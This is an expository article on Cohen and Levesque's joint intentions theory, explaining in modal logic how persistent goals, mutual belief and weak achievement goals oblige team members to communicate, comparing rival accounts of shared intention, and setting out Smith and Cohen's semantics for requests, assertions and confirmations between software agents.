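# Joint intentions theory and the assumption that cooperating agents communicate sincerely

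## Background: belief, commitment and messages as actions

Joint intentions theory is a formal account, written in logic, of what makes several agents into a team. The agents can be people, robots or computer programs. Philip Cohen, then at the research institute SRI International, and Hector Levesque, at the University of Toronto, developed the theory around 1990. They wanted to know when agents who work together need to communicate, and what they need to tell each other. They defined a team's intention entirely in terms of its members' beliefs and goals, so that they could prove from the definitions which facts a member has to pass on.

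The theory's standard example is a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic move at the same time and follow common rules, but nobody would call them a team. In *On Acting Together* (1990), Levesque, Cohen and Nunes contrasted them with two drivers, A and B, who agree that A will lead until B knows the way home. Suppose this agreement consists only of two individual intentions, each known to the other driver. If A realizes that it doesn't know where B lives, A can speed off and leave B behind without breaking the agreement. If B recognizes a street and knows the rest of the way, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery. Either action would be a breach under the theory's definition of acting together.

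### How the theory grew

This work dealt with language first and teams later. Cohen and Perrault had modelled utterances as operators in a planning system, so that a program could plan to ask for something just as it planned to fetch it. In *Speech Acts and Rationality* (1985), Cohen and Levesque gave such systems a logical foundation and derived the effect of a request from general principles about how rational agents form and keep goals. That paper already includes the concept of a persistent goal, on which the later definitions depend.

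In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque built the persistent goal into a theory of individual intention. They wanted to capture the roles that the philosopher Michael Bratman had given to intentions in planning: an intention sets the agent a problem to solve, rules out incompatible intentions, and makes the agent try again after a failure. They published an extension to groups the same year with José Nunes, then presented it to philosophers in *Teamwork* (1991), in the journal *Noûs*.

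Cohen and Levesque (1995) returned to the subject of messages between programs in *Communicative Actions for Artificial Agents*. Smith and Cohen (1996) defined requests, refusals and confirmations as actions that form or dissolve a team in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*. In *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, Smith, Cohen and colleagues (1998) used those definitions to check the fixed dialogue patterns of an existing agent system, KAoS, and corrected one of them.

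Smith and Cohen regarded the formulas as a specification. An agent that satisfies them need not compute with them, or contain any logic at all. Engineers used the specification as a starting point for working systems, including Milind Tambe's STEAM, a software architecture for teams of agents.

### The logical vocabulary

The later proofs need only a few operators. In the table, x is an agent, p a proposition and e an event.

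| Expression | Reading |
|---|---|
| (BEL x p) | p follows from what x believes |
| (GOAL x p) | p follows from what x has chosen to aim for |
| (KNOW x p) | p is true and x believes it |
| ◇p | eventually p: p is true now or at some later time |
| □p | p is true from now on |
| (BEFORE e p) | e has just happened, and p held when it began |
| (AFTER e p) | e happens next, and p holds when it is over |

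KNOW is a weak notion of knowledge, since it includes lucky guesses. Smith and Cohen use BEFORE for two meanings that Cohen and Levesque separate in *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory*, a conference paper from June 1990. Cohen and Levesque give BEFORE the meaning in the table and use PRIOR when one proposition comes true no later than another.

Possible-worlds semantics supplies the truth conditions for BEL and GOAL. A world is a complete course of events, which fixes what happens at every moment. At each moment, each agent has a set of worlds consistent with its beliefs, and (BEL x p) is true when p holds in every world of that set. GOAL is defined in the same way over the set of worlds the agent has chosen to aim for. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) restates the model compactly, with neither set ever empty and all the goal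 worlds inside the set of belief worlds. This semantics implies that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent does. Cohen and Levesque knew of this limitation in 1985 and accepted it.

Later proofs rely on two properties of the model. One is introspection, meaning that agents know their own beliefs and goals. For goals this is an equivalence, (GOAL x p) ≡ (BEL x (GOAL x p)), so an agent that believes it has a goal does have it.

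The other property is that goals are consistent with beliefs, which follows from the nesting of the two sets. Suppose x believes that p will never be true. Then □¬p holds in every belief world, and therefore in every goal world. If x also had ◇p as a goal, ◇p would hold in those same goal worlds, but no world can contain both. So an agent that comes to believe p is impossible no longer has the goal of achieving p. The nesting also implies (BEL x p) ⊃ (GOAL x p), so an agent that believes the sun will rise tomorrow has the sunrise as a goal. GOAL describes the futures an agent is choosing among, including the parts it can't change, so it doesn't imply desire.

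### Mutual belief and common knowledge

In the convoy example, let p be the proposition that if B pulls over, B has car trouble and A should stop. Suppose that A and B both believe p. This one level of belief is not enough if B doesn't believe that A believes p. When B's engine starts to splutter, B may expect A to see a stop, conclude "B knows the way now" and drive on. So B keeps going in a failing car, although A would in fact have stopped. Levesque and colleagues give this as a case where neither driver misreads the other and the convoy still fails.

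With the missing level added, B believes that A believes p, so B would pull over if anything went wrong. But A doesn't know this, so A can't take B's headlights in the mirror as a sign that all is well. For all A knows, B's engine is failing and B is driving on for fear that stopping would be misread. A third level of belief would reassure A, but B might not know that A is reassured. Any finite number of levels leaves a similar doubt at the next one.

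A and B mutually believe p when both believe p, both believe that the other believes p, and so on without end. Cohen and Levesque define mutual belief using a one-sided notion, BMB. (BMB x y p) means that x believes p, believes that y believes p, believes that y believes that x believes p, and so on. In other words, x takes p to be mutually believed, though x may be mistaken. Mutual belief, (MB x y p), holds when both (BMB x y p) and (BMB y x p) hold. In 1985 they expressed the infinite list in finite form: x takes p to be mutually believed exactly when x believes both p and that y takes p to be mutually believed.

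The levels are independent of each other, so a higher one can hold when a lower one fails. In the June 1990 paper, Cohen and Levesque describe a listener who thinks a speaker is lying, but also thinks the speaker is very sure of being convincing. The listener doesn't believe that the speaker believes p, but does believe that the speaker thinks the listener believes p.

Common knowledge has the same endless nesting as mutual belief, but with knowledge in place of belief, so p must also be true. Two people can mutually believe that a shop closes at eight and both be wrong, but they can't have common knowledge of it unless the shop does close at eight. Because KNOW means true belief here, common knowledge is equivalent to p together with mutual belief that p. Cohen and Levesque write this as MK, for mutual knowledge.

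### Persistent goals and individual intention

A GOAL by itself can vanish from one moment to the next. Commitment needs a rule about when an agent may let go, and the persistent goal, PGOAL, provides one. In the version that Levesque and colleagues use, (PGOAL x p q) holds when three conditions do:

1. x believes that p is now false: (BEL x ¬p).
2. x aims for p to be true eventually: (GOAL x ◇p).
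3. x keeps that aim until it believes that p is true, or that p will never be true, or that q is false.

The q is the relativizing condition, the reason for having the goal. The 1985 definition had no such clause, and Levesque and colleagues call an agent without one "fanatically" committed. Adding q allows goals to form chains. For example, x has the goal of buying flour relative to wanting a cake, and drops that goal when x no longer wants the cake.

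Cohen and Levesque illustrated their 1990 theory with a household robot called Willie. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) retells the story with a robot named Bobby. Bobby's owner sends it out to buy beer for that evening. On the way, Bobby meets the owner's partner, who orders it home to clean, and it turns round. Bobby dropped its goal improperly, because when it turned round it didn't believe that it had bought the beer, that buying beer was impossible, or that the owner no longer wanted any. If Bobby had found the shop shut for the night, it would have believed that it could not buy beer for that evening, and going home without any would have been proper.

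The definition doesn't require an agent to act promptly. Bobby's second software version puts off each errand until the last minute, finds a bridge open on the way, and reaches the shop just after closing. It has still kept its persistent goal, because ◇p doesn't specify a time, and under the definition it may now drop that goal. van Zee and colleagues see this as the main gap in the 1990 approach and build a logic in which every intended action has a specified time.

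Intention is a special persistent goal: to have done an action while believing throughout that one was doing it. The belief clause keeps out accidents. A robot with a persistent goal that the hall lamp be off can count itself done if it knocks the plug out while vacuuming. A robot that intended to switch the lamp off has not done what it intended. (In the June 1990 version the agent need only believe, just beforehand, that it is about to do the action.)

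The definition has faults besides the one about time. Creel and colleagues discuss objections that the computer scientist Munindar Singh raised in 1992, the neatest of which concerns repetition. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that p is not yet true, so an agent that has just rung a bell can't intend to have just rung it, and therefore can't intentionally ring it twice in a row. Creel and colleagues repair this by tying each action to an expected outcome. The second ring is expected to warn whoever is within earshot at that moment. Such repairs leave the rule about when an agent may drop a goal more or less intact, and that rule carries over from individual to joint commitments.

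A single agent that comes to believe its goal p is impossible knows by introspection that it has given p up, so it has no need to announce this. A team has no introspection, so its members have to use messages to tell one another that they have dropped a goal.

### Speech acts

Cohen and Levesque took their view of messages from three philosophers. J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), pointed out that some utterances perform an action rather than describe one. Saying "I promise to return", for example, is making a promise. John Searle listed the conditions for performing such an act successfully. For a request, the hearer must be able to do what is asked, it must not be obvious that the hearer would do it anyway, and the speaker must want it done. Paul Grice proposed that a speaker achieves an effect by getting the hearer to recognize the speaker's intention to achieve it.

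Searle's conditions read like a list of rules for requesting. The 1985 paper set out to show that they need not be separate rules, because they follow from how rational agents behave anyway. In rough outline, the derivation begins with speaker x telling an attentive hearer y to do something. By the convention attached to imperatives, y takes it to be mutually believed that x wants y to *think* that x wants y to commit to the act. If y also takes it to be mutually believed that x is sincere, y can conclude that x does want y to commit. A committed agent ends up doing what is in its power, so x wants the act done. If y is helpful towards x and has no contrary goal, y adopts the act as a persistent goal of its own and eventually does it.

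The inference can fail at any of these assumptions. "Go jump in the lake" is an imperative, but when both parties know that the lake is freezing, they also know that x does not have the goal that y jump in. The sincerity assumption therefore fails, and y infers no request. In *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, Cohen and Levesque (1988) count this ability to distinguish insincere or joking imperatives from real requests among the theory's results.

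From 1990 on they defined every communicative act as an attempt with two aims of different strength. Someone who asks you to close the door hopes you will, but is committed only to making sure you understand what they want. They may give up if you refuse, but they will ask again if you didn't hear.

### Software agents without agreed meanings

By the early 1990s programmers were writing software agents that had to exchange information across different machines and ways of representing knowledge. The best-known common language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, a product of the Knowledge Sharing Effort funded by the US defence research agency ARPA. In *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994) describe a message as a wrapper around some content. The wrapper opens with a "performative", a word borrowed from Austin, which marks the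 content as a query, an assertion, a command or some other speech act. For example, an agent looking up the price of IBM shares sends *ask-one* to a stock server, along with the query and the name of the language the query is in. The content can be in any language the two agents share, and KQML software doesn't interpret it.

It was much less clear what a performative committed anyone to. In *Semantics*, a page of notes on the language, Finin called its semantics an open issue and offered only descriptions in ordinary English. Smith and Cohen warned that designers could not be sure others meant the same thing by the same performative, and that they had no guidance when adding new ones.

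Readings of the performative *tell* differed even on whether an agent may offer information that nobody asked for. *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) requires the sender to know that the receiver wants the information, so a *tell* can't open a conversation. Smith and Cohen's definition of asserting, published a year earlier, has no such requirement. An agent built to their definition would break Labrou and Finin's rule by volunteering a fact, and the convoy needs agents that volunteer facts. Labrou and Finin also didn't formally define wanting and intending, because they thought any existing definition would do.

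Smith and Cohen proposed that agents communicate to create, monitor and disband teams, and that a message's meaning should be defined by its effect on the commitments of sender and receiver. They kept two basic acts, requesting and asserting, defined both with the operators above, and built refusals, confirmations and counteroffers from them.

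## What a joint commitment requires of each team member

Levesque and colleagues arrived at their definition of a team by working out how the convoy fails when each driver has only an individual intention to play its part, and they mutually believe this. Neither driver is hiding anything at the start, but either can later learn something that the other doesn't know.

A driver who privately learns that the goal has been achieved or cannot be achieved must abandon it, and is not obliged under the arrangement to wait or explain.

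The convoy can break up even if the drivers are more considerate and neither has learned anything new. Each still knows that the other might privately finish or give up, so each has to watch the other's driving for signs of it. If A makes a turn and B wrongly concludes that A can't lead any more, B starts planning its own route home. The convoy then breaks up while both intentions are intact, because a private discovery was possible.

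In a real convoy, A signals when it is time to start, and the drivers try to keep each other in sight. A avoids doing anything it believes would make B's part impossible. B signals when it recognizes the way, and if there is no signal, A keeps assuming that B is behind. Levesque and colleagues wanted all of this to follow from the definition of acting together, so that the drivers wouldn't have to negotiate each item.

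### A first definition and its flaw

An obvious approach is to treat the pair as a single agent, by taking the definition of a persistent goal and putting mutual belief wherever it has belief. Write (UNTIL p q) for "q stays true until p is true", and let a mutual goal, MG, be the mutual belief that both agents have the goal:

(MG x y p) = (MB x y [(GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (GOAL y ◇p)])

The first attempt at a joint persistent goal, JPG, then had three conditions:

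1. x and y mutually believe that p is now false: (MB x y ¬p).
2. They have p as a mutual goal: (MG x y p).
3. The mutual goal lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false: (UNTIL END (MG x y p)), where END is short for (MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q).

The computer scientist Henry Kautz noticed that this definition doesn't work. Suppose x alone comes to believe that p is impossible. Goals have to be consistent with beliefs, so x no longer has the goal ◇p. The mutual goal is then gone too, because if it still held, x would believe that it had the goal ◇p, and by introspection it would have it. But y has heard nothing, so they don't yet mutually believe that p is impossible, and condition 3 required the mutual goal to last until they did. Condition 3 is therefore false, and because it is a claim about the whole course of events, it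 was also false at the start. Under this definition, two agents have a joint goal only if neither ever makes a private discovery, which excludes exactly the cases in which the convoy failed.

Levesque and colleagues required team members to reach mutual belief about the goal's status before dropping it, so a member who privately learns that the status has changed has to tell the other. They rejected letting the goal lapse as soon as the members stopped mutually believing that it was achievable, because any uncertainty about the other member would then dissolve the agreement, and the convoy would fail as before.

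### The weak achievement goal

The repair was to weaken what each member may assume about the other. The 1990 paper calls the weaker attitude a weak goal, WG. Tambe (1997) records its later renaming as the weak achievement goal, WAG. In the version that Smith and Cohen use, (WAG x y p q) holds when at least one of these cases does:

1. x doesn't believe p is true, and has it as a goal: ¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p).
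2. x believes p is true, and has the goal of making that mutually believed: (BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p)).
3. x believes p will never be true, and has the goal of making that mutually believed: (BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p)).
4. x believes q is false, and has the goal of making that mutually believed: (BEL x ¬q) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y ¬q)).

The 1990 definition has only the first three cases. To see what the fourth adds, suppose A is leading B to a party, and let q be the proposition that the party is on. A gets a call saying it is cancelled. A doesn't believe that they have arrived or that they can't get there, so only case 1 applies under the 1990 definition. A must keep the goal of leading B to the cancelled party until they mutually believe it is off, and nothing gives A the goal of telling B. Case 4 lets A drop the goal of driving there and adopt the goal of telling B. But case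 1 doesn't mention q, so even with case 4, if A knows the party is off but still wants to drive there for some reason, A satisfies the definition without telling B anything.

A weak mutual goal, WMG, is the mutual belief that each member has a WAG towards the other. (Smith and Cohen print WMG without the q, but the definition needs it.) The final JPG differs from the first attempt only in its last condition, where WMG replaces MG and END is unchanged:

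(JPG x y p q) = (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL END (WMG x y p q))

At first, both members have p as a goal, and they mutually believe this. After that, each can count on the other only to still have p as a goal or to intend to report why they no longer do. This lasts until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

Kautz's case no longer causes a contradiction. When x privately concludes that p is impossible, x moves from case 1 to case 3 and the weak mutual goal still holds. The agents are no longer jointly committed to p, since one of them has given it up. But they were jointly committed when they set out, and that earlier commitment determines what x must do next.

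### What follows for each member

Levesque and colleagues proved five theorems about the 1990 definition, all of which omit q. The first is a check that a joint persistent goal reduces to a persistent goal when x and y are the same agent.

The second theorem is that joint commitment implies individual commitment:

(JPG x y p) ⊃ (PGOAL x p) ∧ (PGOAL y p)

The only nontrivial step is showing that x's goal persists. At any later moment when x believes neither that p is true nor that p is impossible, the team cannot mutually believe either, because mutual belief would include x's own belief. The weak mutual goal therefore still holds, so x has a weak goal. Cases 2 and 3 require beliefs that x lacks, so case 1 applies and x has p as a goal. Therefore x keeps the goal until it believes that p has been achieved or is impossible.

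So under a joint commitment, only a belief about p itself releases a member from pursuing p. Member x can't drop p just because it suspects that y has dropped it, or that y suspects x of having dropped it. In the failed convoy, such suspicions were enough to make a member give up the goal. Levesque and colleagues also offer the theorem as an answer to a puzzle of John Searle's. Only individuals act, so a joint intention has to involve individual intentions, but if it is more than their sum, it is unclear where they come from. In the theory, they follow from the joint commitment.

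The third and fourth theorems concern private discoveries. Suppose that x comes to believe that p is impossible while y still knows nothing. There is no mutual belief about p's status, so the weak mutual goal persists, and with it x's weak goal. Since x believes p impossible, x must be in case 3 and have the goal of making the impossibility mutually believed. x stays in case 3 until the mutual belief exists, so this goal is itself persistent:

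(BEL x □¬p) ∧ ¬(MB x y □¬p) ⊃ (PGOAL x (MB x y □¬p))

The fourth theorem is the same, with "p is achieved" in place of "p is impossible". In both theorems, a commitment to tell the team replaces the commitment to p.

The fifth theorem applies this to the convoy. The drivers' joint action is a loop in which A leads and B follows while B doesn't know the way. The loop has ended exactly when B knows the way, so the joint goal counts as achieved when B recognizes a street. By the fourth theorem, B then has a persistent goal of making it mutually believed that B knows the way, so B can no longer just pull over to enjoy the view. Flashing the headlights is one way to achieve that goal.

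The theory therefore predicts that team members will communicate, unless they are together and can all see what has happened. Levesque and colleagues find the same pattern in contracts. A contractor has to do the job and be prepared to show the client that it is done, so contracts usually name concrete deliverables. A contract merely to think about something would be odd, because the client would have nothing to inspect.

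### Two simplifying assumptions

The proofs about private discoveries assume that an agent never changes its mind once it thinks p is unachievable. Suppose A decides the road to B's house is closed, but sees a car come through before telling B. A no longer believes the goal is impossible, so it drops the goal of making B believe that. The definition can handle this, since A can now satisfy its weak goal only through case 1 and has to go back to leading. But A has dropped the goal of informing B without achieving it, so that goal wasn't persistent and the third theorem fails. Levesque and colleagues mention that weaker conditions than a permanent belief would also be enough.

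They also assume that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief, though they acknowledge that an agent might find communication impossible. This restricts the theory to teams that can communicate and will eventually agree about whether their goal is achieved or impossible. If A reports that the road is closed and B doesn't believe it, A has the goal of convincing B while B still has the goal of getting home behind A, so neither can properly stop. Even for teams that will agree, mutual belief is a strong demand because it has infinitely many levels. Wooldridge and Jennings also use mutual belief in *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process*, but they call it an idealization that no system can achieve if its communication might fail.

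The relativizing condition, q, lets a team escape some deadlocks. The team can choose a q that becomes false when a deadline passes or when the members find that they can't settle a disagreement. Once the members mutually believe that q is false, the commitment ends, whatever the state of p. This solution relies heavily on q, and van Zee and colleagues object that Cohen and Levesque leave these "other reasons" for dropping a goal unanalysed. Levesque and colleagues themselves thought it would be better to give agents a changing set of priorities and let a goal give way to a more important one.

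### Joint intention

A joint commitment can have any state of affairs as its object, and the members needn't know how it will come about. A joint intention concerns an action a that they do together:

(JI x y a q) = (JPG x y (DONE x y m?;a) q)

Here m?;a means doing a with m true at the start, and m is the condition that x and y mutually believe they are doing a until they have done it: (UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a))). The definition copies the one for individual intention, again with mutual belief in place of belief. Levesque and colleagues use it to explain some of what agents say to each other while cooperating. Saying "ready" establishes the mutual belief at the start of an action, saying "uh-huh" maintains it, and if the agents take turns, each has to let the other know when its turn has come.

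The joint action a usually consists of parts that the agents do separately, in sequence or at the same time. Both agents are committed to getting the whole action done, so if x does its part and sees y struggling, x will want to do its part again to get the whole action right. But x isn't committed to its own part in isolation. If x and y are lifting a piano together and y turns out to be unable to lift one end, x may leave the other end on the floor, although x could still lift it alone.

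Each member is thus committed to something that includes the other's actions. This troubles philosophers because, as Roth (2014) explains in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, it isn't obvious how one person can intend a shared activity without settling what the other participants will do, and so compromising their autonomy. Joint intentions theory reduces the difficulty by separating goals from intentions. Member x has a persistent goal that covers y's part, but x's intentions cover only x's own actions, and only those intentions lead x to act. Nor does x decide for y, because there is no joint commitment unless y has the same goal and both mutually believe that they share it.

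### Why it might be rational to persist

The second theorem has a consequence that Levesque and colleagues admit is counterintuitive. Suppose x thinks that y has given up on p and is coming to explain why. Then x must keep trying to achieve p, because x doesn't yet believe that p is impossible. One might ask why x shouldn't stop at once, or let y do all the work.

Levesque and colleagues give two reasons for x to stay committed despite a suspicion. First, x knows its partner will eventually tell it if the goal is futile, so x may do more than it strictly needs to, but not forever. Second, if everyone quit at the first suspicion, the project would collapse. They compare this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if neither cooperates than if both do. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque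 say that an agent accepts the overhead of belonging to a team and expects in return to share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

The first reason is sound only if the partner is actually committed and the message arrives. The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma explains why two agents would want *both* to be bound, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to stay bound, since each player in that game gains by defecting.

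Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that suspicion can easily prevent a joint commitment from existing. If x doubts y's goals, x and y don't have a mutual goal, even if y believes they do. The same is true if x merely thinks that y thinks x has doubts. They suggest that this is why international treaties so often depend on verification. Their theory gives no method for detecting deception or recognizing real commitment, and they claim only that it specifies what one would have to recognize.

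### Where rival accounts disagree

Levesque and colleagues used the convoy example to argue against two existing theories. They attributed the model that fails in the example, mutually known individual intentions, to the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller and to the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996), Grosz and Kraus acknowledge that the original version of Grosz's theory, SharedPlans, didn't address the need for agents to commit to their joint activity. But they fixed this differently from joint intentions theory, whose duty to inform they call "strong and rigid".

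Grosz and Kraus use the example of a dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Each intends to make their own dishes, and each also intends *that* the dinner get made and that the other succeed. These "intentions-that" take the place of the joint commitment. If Dan can't make the lasagna but still intends that there be a dinner, he will consider anything that would help, and telling Kate probably would. If he decides to drop the dinner altogether, he will tell her only if some other intention requires it, for instance because he wants her to cook with him again. Grosz and Kraus regard this as an advantage, since some people explain themselves when they back out and others don't, and a designer can build agents of either kind.

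This disagreement matters most for communication. Grosz and Kraus describe more of what people really do, but Levesque and colleagues have the better definition for a team that needs to rely on silence, though it requires more messages. In the convoy, A must be able to take B's silence as a sign that B is still following, which is safe only if B can't leave without telling A. In a SharedPlan, Kate would have to guess at Dan's other intentions before she could infer anything from his silence.

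Not every joint effort justifies these obligations. Smith and colleagues describe a bystander who opens a door for someone struggling with packages. The helper has a persistent goal that lasts only while the helper believes the other person wants the door open. Neither owes the other a report, and little is lost if the arrangement breaks down. Smith and colleagues recommend forming a team when the action takes a long time or uses significant resources. Dunin-Keplicz and Verbrugge (2004) argue that there are degrees of being a team. Their examples range from researchers who openly discuss every change of plan to spies who work for the same goal. If the spies don't know who the others are, it is hard to see how they could have the mutual beliefs that a JPG requires.

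Wooldridge and Jennings object that Levesque and colleagues build one policy into the definition, and they instead separate a commitment, which is a pledge, from a convention, which is a set of rules for monitoring the commitment. Each rule pairs a condition with a goal that a member adopts if it believes the condition holds. One set of three rules gives something close to the JPG, and a designer who wants agents to drop commitments for other reasons can change the rules. The separation is useful, but their version requires each member to keep the original goal until the team has the relevant mutual belief, even if that member already believes the goal is impossible. In the logic of Levesque and colleagues, where goals must be consistent with beliefs, this would bring back Kautz's contradiction.

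Philosophers mainly dispute whether a shared intention is a special kind of intention. Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, sort the positions into a plural stance, on which it is, and a singular stance, on which ordinary intentions about what "we" do are enough. Searle takes the plural stance. He holds that each participant has an intention of the form "we intend", which is biologically primitive and can't be reduced to anything else. His best-known argument concerns business school graduates who have learned that they can help humanity by pursuing their selfish interests. In one version each graduate does so independently, and in the other they first make a pact to help humanity this way. The graduates behave alike in both versions, but only the second group has a collective intention.

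Joint intentions theory can distinguish the two groups without a primitive we-intention. A graduate in the first group who stops believing that selfishness helps humanity can quietly change careers, but one in the second group has to tell the others if the pact created a joint commitment. Grosz and Hunsberger instead distinguish the groups by whether each graduate intends that "we" help humanity. Both accounts use only individuals' beliefs and their goals or intentions. Grosz and Hunsberger nevertheless class joint intentions theory with the plural stance, because its joint intentions reduce to something other than ordinary individual intentions.

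Bratman defends the singular stance. On his account, each participant intends that "we" do something because of and in accordance with each other's intentions, and with subplans that mesh. They need no prior agreement or mutual obligation. Requiring subplans to mesh rules out conflicts that the JPG allows. For example, Kate and Dan might be jointly committed to making dinner while both plan to use the only large pan at seven o'clock. The JPG doesn't require them to address this until one of them notices that the dinner is in danger. Grosz and Kraus include Bratman's requirement in their account, because anyone who intends that the other succeed must avoid plans that conflict with that success.

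The philosopher Margaret Gilbert disagrees with the second theorem. She holds that people can have a shared intention although none of them personally intends to act on it. For example, a committee might resolve to tidy its office while every member privately plans to leave it to the rest. For Gilbert the shared intention can still exist, and no member can cancel it alone. Under joint intentions theory the committee has no joint commitment, because a JPG requires each member to have the goal. Grosz and Hunsberger side with Levesque and colleagues and say that Gilbert's claim doesn't fit their conception of collective intentionality. That seems the right choice for a designer who wants to predict what agents will do, because a shared intention that motivates nobody doesn't help predict their behavior. But Gilbert's account allows a commitment to exist while somebody is breaking it, which the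 JPG can't express.

### Broken commitments

Suppose A and B agree on the convoy at noon and set off. At twenty past twelve, B gets bored and drops the goal. B hasn't learned that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and doesn't tell A anything. Most people would say B broke a commitment.

The definition rules this out. At twenty past twelve B doesn't have p as a goal and isn't trying to report anything, so B has no weak achievement goal and the weak mutual goal has ended. No mutual belief about p's status has replaced it. A JPG at noon would have required the weak mutual goal to last until there was such a belief, so there was no JPG at noon, and A was wrong to think there was. Smith and Cohen acknowledge the problem in a footnote. They would like to say that an agent who changes its mind has "violated" the JPG, but under their model there never was one. They called fixing this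 an active subject of their research.

The fault arises because the definition treats persistence as a fact about the future. Individual commitment has the same defect, so strictly speaking, the robot that turned round on its way to buy beer never had a persistent goal of buying it. The consequences are worse for a team, because A has relied on B. Whether the two drivers are a team at noon depends on what B does later, which A can't check at the time. The duty to inform teammates also isn't quite a duty, since nobody can fail in it. The third and fourth theorems describe what jointly committed agents do, so an agent that does something else was never jointly committed.

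Wooldridge and Jennings make the requirement stricter still. Their logic has branching futures, and their joint commitment requires every member to follow the convention in all of them, even though they say any adequate theory must recognize that cooperation can fail. In the linear model, B's commitment vanishes if B does in fact defect, but in theirs a single possible future in which B defects is enough.

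Grosz and Hunsberger come closer to a repair by adding a rule to SharedPlans that participants may change their intentions about the group's activity only in accordance with a group decision. Dan could then no longer drop his intentions on his own, as Grosz and Kraus had allowed. Grosz and Hunsberger also treat a group decision as a social fact outside the members' minds that creates obligations to adopt or update intentions. An agent that changes its intentions alone still falls outside their definition of collaborative activity, much as B falls outside the JPG. But the obligation still exists, so the others can say what B has broken. Models of social commitment go further and give a violated commitment its own status. They can do this because they store the commitment in a public record, whereas Levesque and colleagues had set out to define a team by what its members believe and want.

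## How requests and confirmations form and dissolve a team

The two drivers in the convoy simply agree to travel together. The definition of a joint persistent goal covers what they believe and want once they have agreed, but not which messages lead to the agreement. Smith and Cohen worked out those messages for the smallest case, in which one agent asks another to do something.

Suppose x, a shop's ordering program, asks y, a courier's dispatch program, to deliver a parcel. After confirming, y delivers the parcel and reports the delivery, and x acknowledges the report. Let a be the delivery, and let D stand for (DONE y a), meaning that y has delivered the parcel. Let q be x's reason for wanting this, which is that the customer still wants the goods.

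### Messages as attempts

x decides what to send, but it can't decide what y does about it. The message is therefore an attempt in Cohen and Levesque's sense, with a goal φ and a minimum acceptable result ψ. Smith and colleagues give the definition as follows, where e is the sending of the message:

(ATT x e φ ψ) = [(BEL x ¬φ) ∧ (GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;◇φ?)) ∧ (INT x e;ψ?)]?;e

A question mark turns a condition into a test, so the formula describes e happening when everything in the square brackets is true. At that moment, x believes that φ is not yet true, wants φ to become true at some point after e, and intends e to produce at least ψ. INT is individual intention, a kind of persistent goal, so x is committed to ψ but not to φ.

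### A commitment that comes before the team

Inside a team, a member's weak achievement goal (WAG) lasts because the JPG requires it to last. When x sends its request there is no team yet, so Smith and Cohen gave the requester a commitment with some persistence of its own. The persistent weak achievement goal, PWAG, is the WAG with PGOAL in place of GOAL. (PWAG x y p q) holds when at least one of these cases does:

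1. ¬(BEL x p) ∧ (PGOAL x p)
2. (BEL x p) ∧ (PGOAL x (MB x y p))
3. (BEL x □¬p) ∧ (PGOAL x (MB x y □¬p))
4. (BEL x ¬q) ∧ (PGOAL x (MB x y ¬q))

Smith and Cohen intend a PWAG to mean that an agent pursues p and, on finding p achieved, impossible or irrelevant, adopts a persistent goal of making that mutually believed. Their formula is slightly weaker. Suppose x is in case 1 on Monday and learns on Tuesday that the parcel has arrived. x's goal of getting it delivered has ended properly, but nothing in Monday's PWAG requires x to move to case 2 and adopt the goal of making the arrival mutually believed. In a JPG, the UNTIL clause forces that move. A PWAG outside a JPG would need a similar clause, and Smith and Cohen assume one in their results.

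### The request

Write R for x's own commitment to the delivery, (PWAG x y D q). A request, (REQ x y e a q), is an attempt with these two parts:

- Goal φ: D ∧ (PWAG y x D R)
- Minimum result ψ: (BMB y x (PWAG x y φ))

(The 1998 paper drops the D inside y's PWAG in the goal, evidently by mistake, since the 1996 version includes it.)

In making the request, x wants y to deliver the parcel and to be committed to delivering it because x wants it delivered. If y's driver left the parcel at the right door by accident, the parcel would be delivered, but x's request would not have achieved its goal. At a minimum, x wants y to believe it is mutually believed that x has a persistent weak achievement goal (PWAG) covering both the delivery and y's commitment to it.

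x commits itself when it sends the request, before y has answered. In their Proposition 3, Smith and Cohen conclude that x has the commitment it announces, assuming x is sincere. If the customer cancels while y is still considering the job, x has to tell y. Smith and Cohen describe x as already treating y as a team member, and they think x can safely do this because it can expect either a confirmation or a refusal. But their definitions don't oblige y to reply, because y has no commitment to x yet. If y ignored the request, x would stay committed until it concluded that y will never deliver the parcel or that the customer no longer wants it.

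### Assertions, confirmations and refusals

Smith and Cohen's other basic message is the assertion. (ASSERT x y e p) is an attempt with these parts:

- Goal φ: (BEL y (BEFORE e (BEL x p)))
- Minimum result ψ: (BMB y x (BEFORE e (GOAL x (AFTER e φ))))

The goal of an assertion is for y to believe that x believed p when x began to speak. An assertion can therefore achieve its goal even if y thinks x is honestly mistaken. The minimum result is that y takes it to be mutually believed that x had this goal. (The 1996 definition prints the agents after BMB in the opposite order, but the explanation and proof that follow it require the order that gives this reading.) The 1998 paper replaces ASSERT with INFORM, which has the more ambitious goal of mutual belief in p itself. Its minimum result is mutual belief that the speaker believes p.

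A confirmation and a refusal are assertions about the speaker's own commitment:

- (CONFIRM y x e a q) = (ASSERT y x e (PWAG y x D R))
- (REFUSE y x e a q) = (ASSERT y x e □¬(PWAG y x D R))

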